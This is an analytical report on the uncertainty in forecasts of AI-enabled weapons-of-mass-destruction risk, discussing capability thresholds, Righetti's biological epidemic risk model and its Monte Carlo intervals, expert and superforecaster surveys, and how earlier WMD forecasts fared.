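# Uncertainty in forecasts of AI-enabled WMD risk: capability pace, governance, attacks and defences

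## What a forecast of AI-enabled WMD risk has to estimate

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the last of which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The grouping dates from 1948, when a United Nations commission listed atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any later weapon of comparable destructive effect. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) records that wording, which the UN General Assembly still relied on in the 1990s.

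Terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction have mostly killed far fewer people than the name suggests. Peter Bergen recounts the history in the West Point journal CTC Sentinel (2026). Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, killed 13 people with a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. By comparison, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

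Artificial intelligence might change that record. A forecast of AI-enabled WMD risk estimates how likely an attack is over some period and how much harm to expect from it. Both estimates depend on four things that nobody can measure well: how fast AI capabilities arrive, how effective governance is, how often capability leads to a real attack, and how fast defences improve.

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might build or use a weapon of mass destruction. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with AI than with other tools, such as the internet. If 10 in 100 volunteers finish a laboratory exercise with a search engine and 15 in 100 finish it with a chatbot, the uplift is five percentage points, regardless of the chatbot's score on a written exam.

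A capability threshold is a stated level of AI performance at which a developer or government expects risk to rise enough to require action. The leading AI companies promised to set such thresholds in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the results. OpenAI's "High" level applies if a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards known biological or chemical threats, which a laboratory can in principle test. Google DeepMind's threshold applies if uplift to low- and medium-resourced actors adds expected harm "at severe scale", so deciding whether a model has reached it requires a forecast of risk.

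A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened per year in the past, so it depends on which events the analyst groups together. Bergen reports that the Islamic State used crude chemical bombs dozens of times, so the base rate of chemical attacks by armed groups is well above zero. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. An analyst who counts both as "WMD terrorism" gets an average that is too low for chemical attacks and too high for sophisticated biological ones.

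### The chain from capability to harm

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies an AI model with weapons-relevant capabilities as a hazard, meaning something that may or may not lead to harm, because the same knowledge is also useful for medical research. Several more things must go wrong before anyone is hurt.

| Step | What has to be true | Where the main uncertainty lies |
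|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system can do a task that matters for a weapon | Pace of AI capabilities |
| Access | A threat actor can use the system for that task | Governance: safeguards, release decisions, security |
| Intent | The actor wants such an attack and prefers it to easier means | Conversion of capability into attacks |
| Physical success | The actor gets the materials and makes something that works | Conversion into attacks; governance of materials |
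| Concealment | Nobody discovers and stops the work in time | Governance and defences |
| Damage | The attack reaches people and the response fails to contain it | Defences |

The assignment is rough. AI progress belongs mainly to the first row, but better systems may also help with the physical work in lower rows and help the people developing detection and treatment. Access depends heavily on how a developer releases a model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so it stays in circulation whatever its developer later decides.

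Intent is easy to overlook in a forecast of AI-enabled WMD risk. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI is more likely to assist conventional attacks than WMD attacks. It cites the January 2025 Las Vegas car bombing, which police described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Someone who uses AI to build a conventional bomb has not moved closer to a WMD attack, and may have chosen the bomb instead of a WMD.

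Anterola and colleagues compress the chain into a formula:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H the expected harm from a success. The first three rows of the table mostly affect N, the next two affect P, and the last affects H. A second formula, common in national security work and adopted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. It covers similar factors, but vulnerability has no natural unit, so the formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation.

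P is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each step, given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. For illustration, suppose an attempt has three steps with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 2%, which gives a total of 0.1%. If AI raises the first probability to 90%, the total rises ninefold to 0.9%, but it can't exceed 2% unless the last step also becomes more likely to succeed. Sceptics tend to cite the ceiling and worried analysts the ninefold rise, and both have the arithmetic right. The possible increase also depends on the starting point. If the first probability were already 80%, improving that step could raise the total by at most a quarter.

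A step is less of a bottleneck when an actor has more than one way to complete it. If two independent routes have a 20% and a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model with only one route per step therefore understates the risk.

### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Some of the uncertainty in a forecast comes from chance, which no amount of research would remove. A routine traffic stop, for example, might expose one group but not an identical group with the same plans. Other uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Nobody knows well what share of science graduates could complete a difficult laboratory procedure with an AI system's help, but a large enough trial would narrow the estimate.

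Most real questions involve both chance and ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of someone about to roll a die after seeing only three of its sides, one marked with a star and two blank. Depending on the unseen sides, the probability of rolling a star is anywhere from one sixth to four sixths. Extrapolating from the visible sides gives one third. A forecaster who reports only that figure accounts for the chance in the roll but hides the range that comes from ignorance about the die. Lohn holds that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness.

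The case for that view is strong for biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that analysts can check every term of N × P × H against incident data for cybercrime, but can observe none of them for biology. The inputs to a biological model are structured expert judgements, with no record of past attacks to correct them.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the US policy research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a state in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. The future of AI fits this definition. The Federation of American Scientists describes three camps, which regard AI as an overhyped product, a general-purpose technology like electricity, or the precursor of autonomous systems that may escape human control. Each camp reasons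 from different precedents, and a trial that settled one laboratory question would leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list the relevant events for frontier AI, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. That may be right for AI in general, but it seems too strong for WMD, because the weapon types and most of the obstacles are old. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* found no credible claim, as of August 2025, that AI models were suggesting new routes to biological weapons, so it treated AI mainly as a source of uplift on existing routes. There is deep uncertainty about how far AI will advance and about weapons nobody has yet conceived, but evidence can reduce much of the rest.

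### Prediction, conditional forecast, projection

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an event if something else is true. It estimates a 1.0% annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker if AI crosses certain thresholds and nobody adds mitigations, compared with 0.15% otherwise.

A prediction states what will happen or how likely it is, all things considered, so it also requires the probability of the condition. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance (an invented figure) that AI will have crossed the thresholds by 2028, and assumes no new mitigations in either case, the prediction for that year is 0.4 × 1.0% + 0.6 × 0.15%, or about 0.5%.

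A projection works out what follows from stated assumptions without claiming that they will hold. If AI crosses the thresholds at the start of 2028 and nothing else changes for five years, the chance of at least one such epidemic over that period is about 5%. This figure can be useful even to people who expect defences to change, and planners often want it in order to see the risk of leaving defences unchanged.

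Climate science has made this distinction for longer. The Swiss National Centre for Climate Services' *Projection*, quoting the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), separates projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions "that may or may not be realized". The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* adds that a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it "most likely". With WMD estimates, this change is usually less explicit and happens when a headline reports the 1.0% without the condition it depends on.

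### Why the weapons differ

Information alone is not enough to build a nuclear weapon, which also requires weapons-usable fissile material, large facilities and goods from closely regulated supply chains. Before the attacks of September 2001, a Pakistani nuclear scientist showed Osama bin Laden a sketch of how to build a bomb, and bin Laden claimed to have the fissile material. Bergen writes that al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste, and no bomb followed. A chatbot that provides a better sketch does not make fissile material easier to get. The difficulty with radiological weapons is also getting the material, and the European Leadership Network concludes that language models are more likely to help terrorists with chemical and biological weapons than with nuclear or radiological ones.

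AI can also raise nuclear risk without helping anyone acquire a weapon. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports that several nuclear-armed states are testing or using AI in early warning and targeting. These states already have weapons, and the danger is that a crisis escalates through miscalculation. Estimates based on someone acquiring a weapon leave out this risk.

Chemical weapons are hard to make because governments control many of the precursors, or ingredient chemicals, and because the substances can kill the people handling them. The Islamic State at its height taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet its most ambitious chemical programme, between 2015 and 2017, produced an agent only at relatively low concentrations. When its predecessor in Iraq set off chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007, the CIA officer in charge of operations against the network said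 that the blast, not the chemical, was killing people. AI has so far been applied to a different part of the problem, identifying toxic compounds. In 2022 researchers showed that a drug-discovery model could generate a list of thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours. Bergen cites the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, who replied that such a list does not show that anyone could make the compounds or that they would be stable and effective.

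Biological weapons depend more on skill. Much of the equipment and material overlaps with legitimate medicine and agriculture, so controls on goods are less effective. The main obstacle for most people is a lack of tacit knowledge, which scientists acquire at the bench and seldom write down. The FBI concluded that the man behind the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, which killed five people, was a government biological weapons researcher with access to high-security laboratories. AI can explain and troubleshoot, so it can help more directly with a lack of skill than with a shortage of uranium. Physical obstacles remain, but Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation to turn some of them into informational ones, and they think today's bottlenecks offer only temporary reassurance.

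### More able actors, or abler ones

AI could enable more people to mount an attack, or it could increase what the most capable attackers can do. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) calls these diffusion and amplification. Bajema and Zarka call them "uplift" and "raising the ceiling", which restricts "uplift" to novices. In the formula, diffusion mostly raises N, along with P for weaker actors, while amplification mostly raises H.

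Whether the number of actors or their capability matters more depends on how many steps an attack requires. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, finds that powerful actors are the most likely source of a biological event even though weak actors vastly outnumber them, but that this can reverse quickly as the number of necessary steps falls. In an invented example, 100 strong actors each have an 80% chance of completing each step, and 100,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance. If all of them attempt a ten-step task, the expected number of successes is about 11 among the strong actors and 0.01 among the weak. For a four-step task, the figures are about 41 and 160. An AI system that removes steps can therefore change which actors are most likely to attack. It can also change which policies help, since deterrence and arms control work on states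 in ways they do not work on scattered individuals.

### Why most of the numbers are about biology

AI's strengths match the remaining obstacles to a weapon most closely in biology, and the worst case for a pathogen that spreads from person to person is more severe than for a chemical release. Both are good reasons to pay attention to biology, but some of the attention has more to do with who measures the risk. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI safety work focuses on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and organised groups. They write that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details on chemical attacks, partly because the companies lack the necessary classified information.

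The number of estimates is therefore a poor guide to where the danger lies. A forecaster also cannot estimate chemical risk by scaling a biological figure. Hersman and Nelson stress that building and using a chemical weapon involves different technical steps. The past attempts, likely attackers and plausible death tolls also differ, so the forecaster has to estimate N, P and H separately for chemical weapons.

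## How separate uncertainties combine in a risk model

Luca Righetti, of the non-profit research organisation GovAI, has estimated every term for one kind of biological attack and multiplied them together. His model covers epidemics that a lone attacker or a group of at most five starts deliberately, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The 0.15% and 1.0% quoted earlier come from this model. He chose epidemics because few other attacks could kill as many people, and very small groups because they are among the least able attackers today, which leaves AI the most room to change what they can do.

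### The six parameters

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Parameter | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | People with the relevant education and enough money | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
| L | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Expert forecasts, with almost no direct data |
| O | Share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside a trial | Past plots, error rates in other work, forecasts |
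| R | Share who would try in a given year | Comparisons with other rare violence |
| E | Probability that a release becomes an epidemic | Mostly private conversations with experts |
| D | Deaths if it does | The record of natural epidemics |

A and R together give N, the number of attempts in the earlier formula N × P × H. L, O and E together give P, the probability of success, and D is H, the harm. The first four parameters differ between three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and other people with the means to try.

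L depends on how long people keep going. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in one month of effort, about half drop out each time the duration doubles, so 16% last six months and 4% last two years. In a survey he drew on, the median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Combining these, he finds that 63% of the successes would come from people who persist for at least a year. AI that helped only this group would change L little. To raise L much, it has to shorten the work to the three to six months that a typical attacker might put in.

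O is a probability conditional on success at the laboratory work. Someone who has succeeded at that is probably more capable or more determined than average, and so more likely to succeed at the rest. Righetti therefore starts from about 20% for people in general and adjusts upwards. Without the adjustment, the model would count the same lack of ability twice.

The summary tables mislabel O, which could mislead anyone trying to reproduce the results. They describe it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", with values of about 67% for PhDs and 26% or 33% for the others. The chapter on the parameter correctly defines it as the share who succeed, and gives 65%, 26% and 26%. Righetti argues there that PhDs should have the higher value because they can give more plausible reasons for their work, which makes no sense if O is the share who get caught. If O were the share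 stopped, the central values would also give about 306,000 capable people at present, whereas the published figure is 89,000. The chapter also mentions an upward adjustment to 50%, but of the three values given for people without PhDs, 26% comes closest to the published totals.

### From ranges to an interval

Each of the six parameters is a guess with a range around it. Multiplying all the low ends, and then all the high ends, would give far too wide a range, because the six guesses are unlikely to be all too low or all too high. Suppose two independent factors are lognormal, so that for each one a value three times the median is as likely as a third of the median. If each has a 90% interval whose top is ten times its bottom, multiplying the ends gives a range whose top is 100 times its bottom. The top of the product's actual 90% interval is only about 26 times its bottom.

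Monte Carlo simulation does this calculation by repeated random sampling. A computer draws one value for each parameter from its distribution, multiplies the values and records the result. Righetti ran this 100,000 times, using lognormal distributions for most quantities and, for shares, a distribution that cannot exceed 100%. When the results are sorted from lowest to highest, the 5,000th and 95,000th mark the ends of the 90% interval, and the middle one is the median. The simulation adds no knowledge about the world, so if an input range is too narrow, the output range will be too narrow as well.

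### What happens if AI crosses two thresholds

AI crosses Righetti's first threshold when a randomised trial shows that it adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who complete a demanding virology exercise within three months, raising it from about 1% to 11%. It crosses the second when it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, three-person teams with only the internet scored 3.5. The scenario assumes that nobody adds mitigations because it is meant to show what mitigations would be worth.

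| Estimate (90% interval) | Baseline | Both thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Model: capable people | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Model: epidemic, per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Model: deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers: epidemic, per year | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
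| Reviewers: deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The second threshold has a smaller effect in the model than one might expect, because Righetti leaves O unchanged. He reasons that AI's practical help roughly offsets the lower ability of the newcomers, who get past the laboratory stage only because of AI.

In a further scenario, AI or some other technology also helps to identify a virus that is more likely to spread. The annual probability rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000, mainly because Righetti raises the average death toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. This scenario is an example of amplification, whereas the two thresholds in the table mostly reflect diffusion.

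Righetti summarises the effect of the two thresholds as 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion. "Expected" normally means an average over all possibilities, but these figures are medians of the simulated results. One sign of this is that 0.15% of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750, not 2,000. The averages are much larger than the medians because the high results are so far above the rest. If the published intervals are roughly lognormal, the averages are about four times the medians, or about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 with both thresholds crossed. Crossing both thresholds would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, rather than 12,000. The same method gives an average baseline probability of about 0.35% a year.

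A median gives a middling guess about the world, but someone comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it would prevent needs the average. A US National Academies committee that reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment held that, for policy decisions, all uncertainty must eventually go into probabilities, whether it comes from data or from judgement. However, the average depends heavily on the most extreme outcomes, where the evidence is thinnest. Righetti compared estimates of an epidemic's average death toll, which mostly ranged from 1 million to 4.5 million and fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million once he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

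### The reviewers

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti picked experts who had published differing views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters based on their answers in an earlier, larger survey, described in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Each reviewer gave a low and a high value for every parameter, saw the model's output for those values, and then gave a final judgement, which could differ from that output. After seeing a summary of everyone's answers, they could revise their own again.

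The reviewers' medians were close to the model's, but this is weaker support for the model than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning. He acknowledges that this may have anchored them. He combined their intervals by taking the median of their low values and the median of their high values. The result describes how unsure a typical reviewer was, but not how much the reviewers disagreed. On several parameters, some of their 90% intervals did not overlap.

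The experts alone expected a smaller effect from AI. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, less than fivefold, and their median annual probability rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, and another thought the cost of equipment and materials would cap the increase. A third thought AI might have a stronger effect than others believed.

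### Which group supplies the added risk

The central values can be multiplied by hand. Arrows mark the values that change when AI crosses both thresholds.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Also overcome practical obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
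| Attempts per million people a year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic (E) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Epidemic, per year | 0.12% → 0.23% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

The columns add up to 0.16% at baseline and 1.13% with both thresholds crossed, close to the simulated 0.15% and 1.05%. At baseline, PhDs are about a sixth of the capable people but account for roughly three quarters of the risk, because in the model they try ten times as often as science graduates. Science graduates account for about two thirds of the added risk, and the two groups without PhDs together account for almost nine tenths. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also says that the real risk depends on whom the tools help most.

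Only part of the increase comes from something a trial would measure. The trial in the first threshold concerns science graduates in a laboratory, and raising their success rate from 1% to 11% while leaving everything else unchanged takes the total from 0.16% to 0.47%. In a footnote, Righetti adds that AI strong enough to help graduates might double the success rate of PhDs, and that more people might try if they knew their chances had improved, so he doubles the attempt rate for graduates. His table also doubles the attempt rate for other people and raises their laboratory success rate tenfold. These additional assumptions are plausible, but they account for two thirds of the added risk. Removing only the doubled attempt rates would lower the total from 1.13% to 0.68%. One reviewer considered raising the attempt rate but decided it was too speculative.

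Ability and willingness multiply, so a forecaster who studies them one at a time will miss much of the danger. When Righetti raises only the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, median deaths stay below 10,000 a year. Deaths stay below 33,000 when only their attempt rate rises, to one per million. With both changes, deaths exceed 100,000.

### Where the width of the interval comes from

The baseline interval for the annual probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold range. To see which parameters cause it, it helps to work with logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If the factors are independent, the variances of those logarithms add up too. For a lognormal quantity, the variance follows from the ends of the 90% interval:

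Log-variance = (ln(upper ÷ lower) ÷ 3.29)²

A normal distribution's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the interval for the number of capable people, 23,000 to 405,000, gives a log-variance of 0.76. The interval for escalation, 10% to 40%, gives 0.18. The total log-variance for the annual probability is 1.67, and most of the remaining 0.73 comes from the attempt rate, the only other parameter in the calculation.

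| Source of uncertainty | Log-variance | Share | Width of the interval if this were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of capable people (A, L, O) | 0.76 | 46% | 23-fold |
| Escalation (E) | 0.18 | 11% | 55-fold |
| Remainder, mostly the attempt rate (R) | 0.73 | 44% | 24-fold |

A perfect count of capable people would narrow the interval from 70-fold to 23-fold. A laboratory trial would narrow it less, because it would provide evidence about L but little about A or O. Better evidence on ability is worth having, but the forecast would still be uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

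This split probably understates how much the attempt rate contributes to the uncertainty. For PhDs, who account for most of the baseline risk, Righetti puts the rate between 0.03 and 3 per million a year. That hundredfold range has a log-variance of 1.96, more than the total of 1.67. The total can be smaller because the simulation adds up three groups, and a low draw for one often offsets a high draw for another. Within the PhD group, the attempt rate accounts for about 60% of the variance, the number of capable people for 35% and escalation for 5%. Righetti also names the PhDs' attempt rate as a main reason for the wide intervals.

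Errors in the estimates for different groups can be assumed to cancel only if they are independent, and they may not be. If analysts have misjudged how many people want to cause an epidemic, they have probably erred in the same direction for all three groups. Such correlated errors would widen the interval.

The range for escalation also looks too narrow. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that any known virus within an attacker's reach could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. But the 40% reflects uncertainty about a fact that is the same for every attacker, like the unseen sides of Lohn's die. E is about 40% for all attackers if such a virus exists and close to zero if none does. Answers from experts and superforecasters in the larger survey split into two clusters in the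 same way. An interval from 10% to 40% leaves out the near-zero case, so the low end of the risk estimate ought to be closer to zero, though the average hardly changes.

### A sevenfold shift inside a seventyfold interval

The estimate with both thresholds crossed, 1.0%, lies inside the baseline interval. This overlap doesn't cast doubt on the difference between the two estimates, as it might with independent measurements, because the same unknowns enter both. If the true attempt rate were a tenth of what Righetti assumes in every group, the central values would give 0.016% at baseline and 0.11% with the thresholds crossed. Both are far lower, but the increase is still sevenfold. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that crossing the thresholds would raise the risk than about the level of risk before or after.

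The sevenfold ratio is itself uncertain because it depends on the mix of attackers. In the model, crossing the thresholds doubles the risk from PhDs and multiplies the risk from science graduates by 22 and from other people by 20. The sevenfold figure is an average of these, weighted by each group's share of baseline risk. It falls towards two if almost all of today's risk comes from PhDs.

The model's attempt rates may be too high. If they hold for everyone in each group, they imply two to three attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of them failures and nearly all by people without a PhD. That is many more than the public record contains, although the record surely misses some. An appendix to Righetti's own work gives a much lower rate for people in general, about one in a billion a year, or a thirtieth of what the model uses for science graduates. If that rate is the baseline for both groups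 without PhDs, and the other changes are as before, the risk rises from 0.12% to 0.28%, a little more than double. The size of AI's effect in this model therefore depends on how often people with modest training would make an attempt, which no test of an AI system can measure.

The ratio is enough for some decisions. A developer choosing between two ways of releasing a model, for example, may only need to know which carries more risk. But a government weighing biosecurity against other public spending needs to know the level of risk, so the whole seventyfold range matters.

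### Timing, other attackers and other weapons

The model does not cover when AI will cross the thresholds, or whether it already has. Under the model's assumptions and with no mitigations, a 10% probability of a crossing by a given year implies an annual risk of 0.24% for that year, and a 90% probability implies 0.92%. Disagreement about timing can therefore change the estimate about fourfold, as much as the whole interval for escalation does. AI's capabilities could also exceed the thresholds. If half of science graduates could do the laboratory work with AI's help, instead of 11%, the central values would give an annual risk of about 3% from that group alone.

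The limit of five people excludes organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo. The model also omits state programmes, accidents, attacks with diseases that do not spread between people, and outbreaks that kill fewer than 10,000. Righetti suggests treating the estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at a given level of capability. This is reasonable insofar as the missing pathways can only add to the total, but the true risk from the pathway it models could be well below 0.15%.

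Models for other weapons would also need different parameters. A chemical release does not spread from person to person, so its model would not include E. A nuclear or radiological model would need a term for getting the material. For conventional explosives, GovAI's *Luca Righetti* page lists a separate paper on how AI might affect terrorist bomb plots.

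## What experts estimate and how past forecasts fared

Righetti built his estimate from separate components. Other researchers ask informed people for the overall probability and leave each of them to judge how ability, intent and defences combine. Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey of this kind so far on AI and biological weapons, which also supplied Righetti's superforecasters.

### The 2025 survey

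The respondents were 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it for thirteen scenarios in which AI reached a stated capability by early 2026, and for several combinations of capabilities and countermeasures.

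| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory screening of genetic orders | 0.4% |

The last row combines two policies. AI companies keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Major economies also require companies that make DNA and RNA to order to check their customers and orders. The median expert expects the two policies together to remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds, if companies and governments carry them out.

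The superforecasters' answers were similar. The agreement is some reassurance that the experts weren't simply talking up their own subject.

The median expert assigned a higher risk to an AI system that does well on a written test than to one that lets half of non-experts make a virus. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because the second system has removed one of the main obstacles to an attack, while the first may or may not help anyone with laboratory work. With 46 respondents, the difference may be noise, or respondents may have taken the test result as a sign that AI would also help people who already have laboratory skills. Either way, the survey can't support fine comparisons between capabilities.

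### A threshold that AI had already crossed

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory work. Williams and colleagues also asked when AI would match the top team on it, and the median respondent expected this only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the researchers and SecureBio, a non-profit that helped to write the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so, at least five years before the median respondent expected. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

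The 0.3% baseline averages over futures in which AI passes the test early and futures in which it does not. A forecaster who held both median views could consistently give AI at most a 20% chance of passing by early 2026, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. By the respondents' own reasoning, 1.5% replaced the baseline once AI had passed.

But forecasters who answered after AI had passed the test gave lower estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two results suggest that passing a test seems more alarming before an AI system does it than afterwards, but they come from separate samples and so do not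 show that anyone changed their mind. The test itself also warrants caution because, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, it covers standard methods that researchers use every day and does not measure hazard as such.

Respondents to the later survey also disagreed widely. A quarter put the probability at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. The middle half of the estimates spans a 200-fold range, wider than the 90% interval in Righetti's model. The earlier survey's charts could make opinion look less divided, because their error bars are confidence intervals for the median. These intervals show how precisely the sample estimates the median, and they narrow as more people answer, however much those people disagree.

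Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after learning that AI had helped novices less in a laboratory trial than most forecasters had predicted. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so conformity may explain some of the convergence.

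Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical future trials. The median estimate was 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded at the core laboratory tasks. Experts in the earlier survey estimated 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. The conditions are not identical, but forecasters seem to agree more about the implications of practical ability than about those of test scores.

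### Forecasts from 2005 and 2008

Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. He asked the same people about all four kinds of weapon. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published these results:

| Attack | Within 5 years: median (average) | Within 10 years: median (average) |
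|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere in the world | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Terrorist "dirty bomb" affecting a major portion of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

Both deadlines have passed, and Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of the four attacks had happened. The respondents also overestimated how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Their median forecast was four new nuclear states in ten years and six in twenty, but only North Korea, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, became one.

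Some of the answers look careless. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, which makes sense only if the second five years carry no risk. Rounding answers on a long questionnaire can easily produce such a result, and nobody asked the respondents to explain their reasoning.

In December 2008 the WMD Commission, set up by the US Congress, forecast in its report *World at Risk* that it was "more likely than not that a weapon of mass destruction will be used" by terrorists somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". Its later progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*, reprints the sentence. In January 2010 the commission restated the forecast as a unanimous threat assessment and added that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear (WMD Commission, 2010).

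The kind of terrorist attack most readers would have imagined did not happen by the deadline. Whether the forecast failed depends on how small an attack counts. Commissioner Henry Sokolski said in an interview for the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that the forecast rested on a government estimate under which the attack could be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". In April 2013 someone mailed letters containing a toxin to President Obama and a US senator, and nobody was hurt. A generous reader could count those letters as the predicted attack, but on that reading the forecast did not warn of mass destruction.

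The commission also explained little of its reasoning. Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* objects that in more than 100 pages the commissioners never explain how they arrived at "more likely than not", beyond saying that they had talked to many experts. This is a more serious fault than being wrong, because readers who can't see the reasoning can't revise the estimate when circumstances change.

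### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts between June and October 2022. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and then tried to persuade one another in teams. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including some on biological and nuclear weapons.

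The participants' forecasts were least accurate on AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the progress that AI later made on four mathematics and language benchmarks. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. On these tests and the virology test, forecasters consistently underestimated how fast AI scores would rise.

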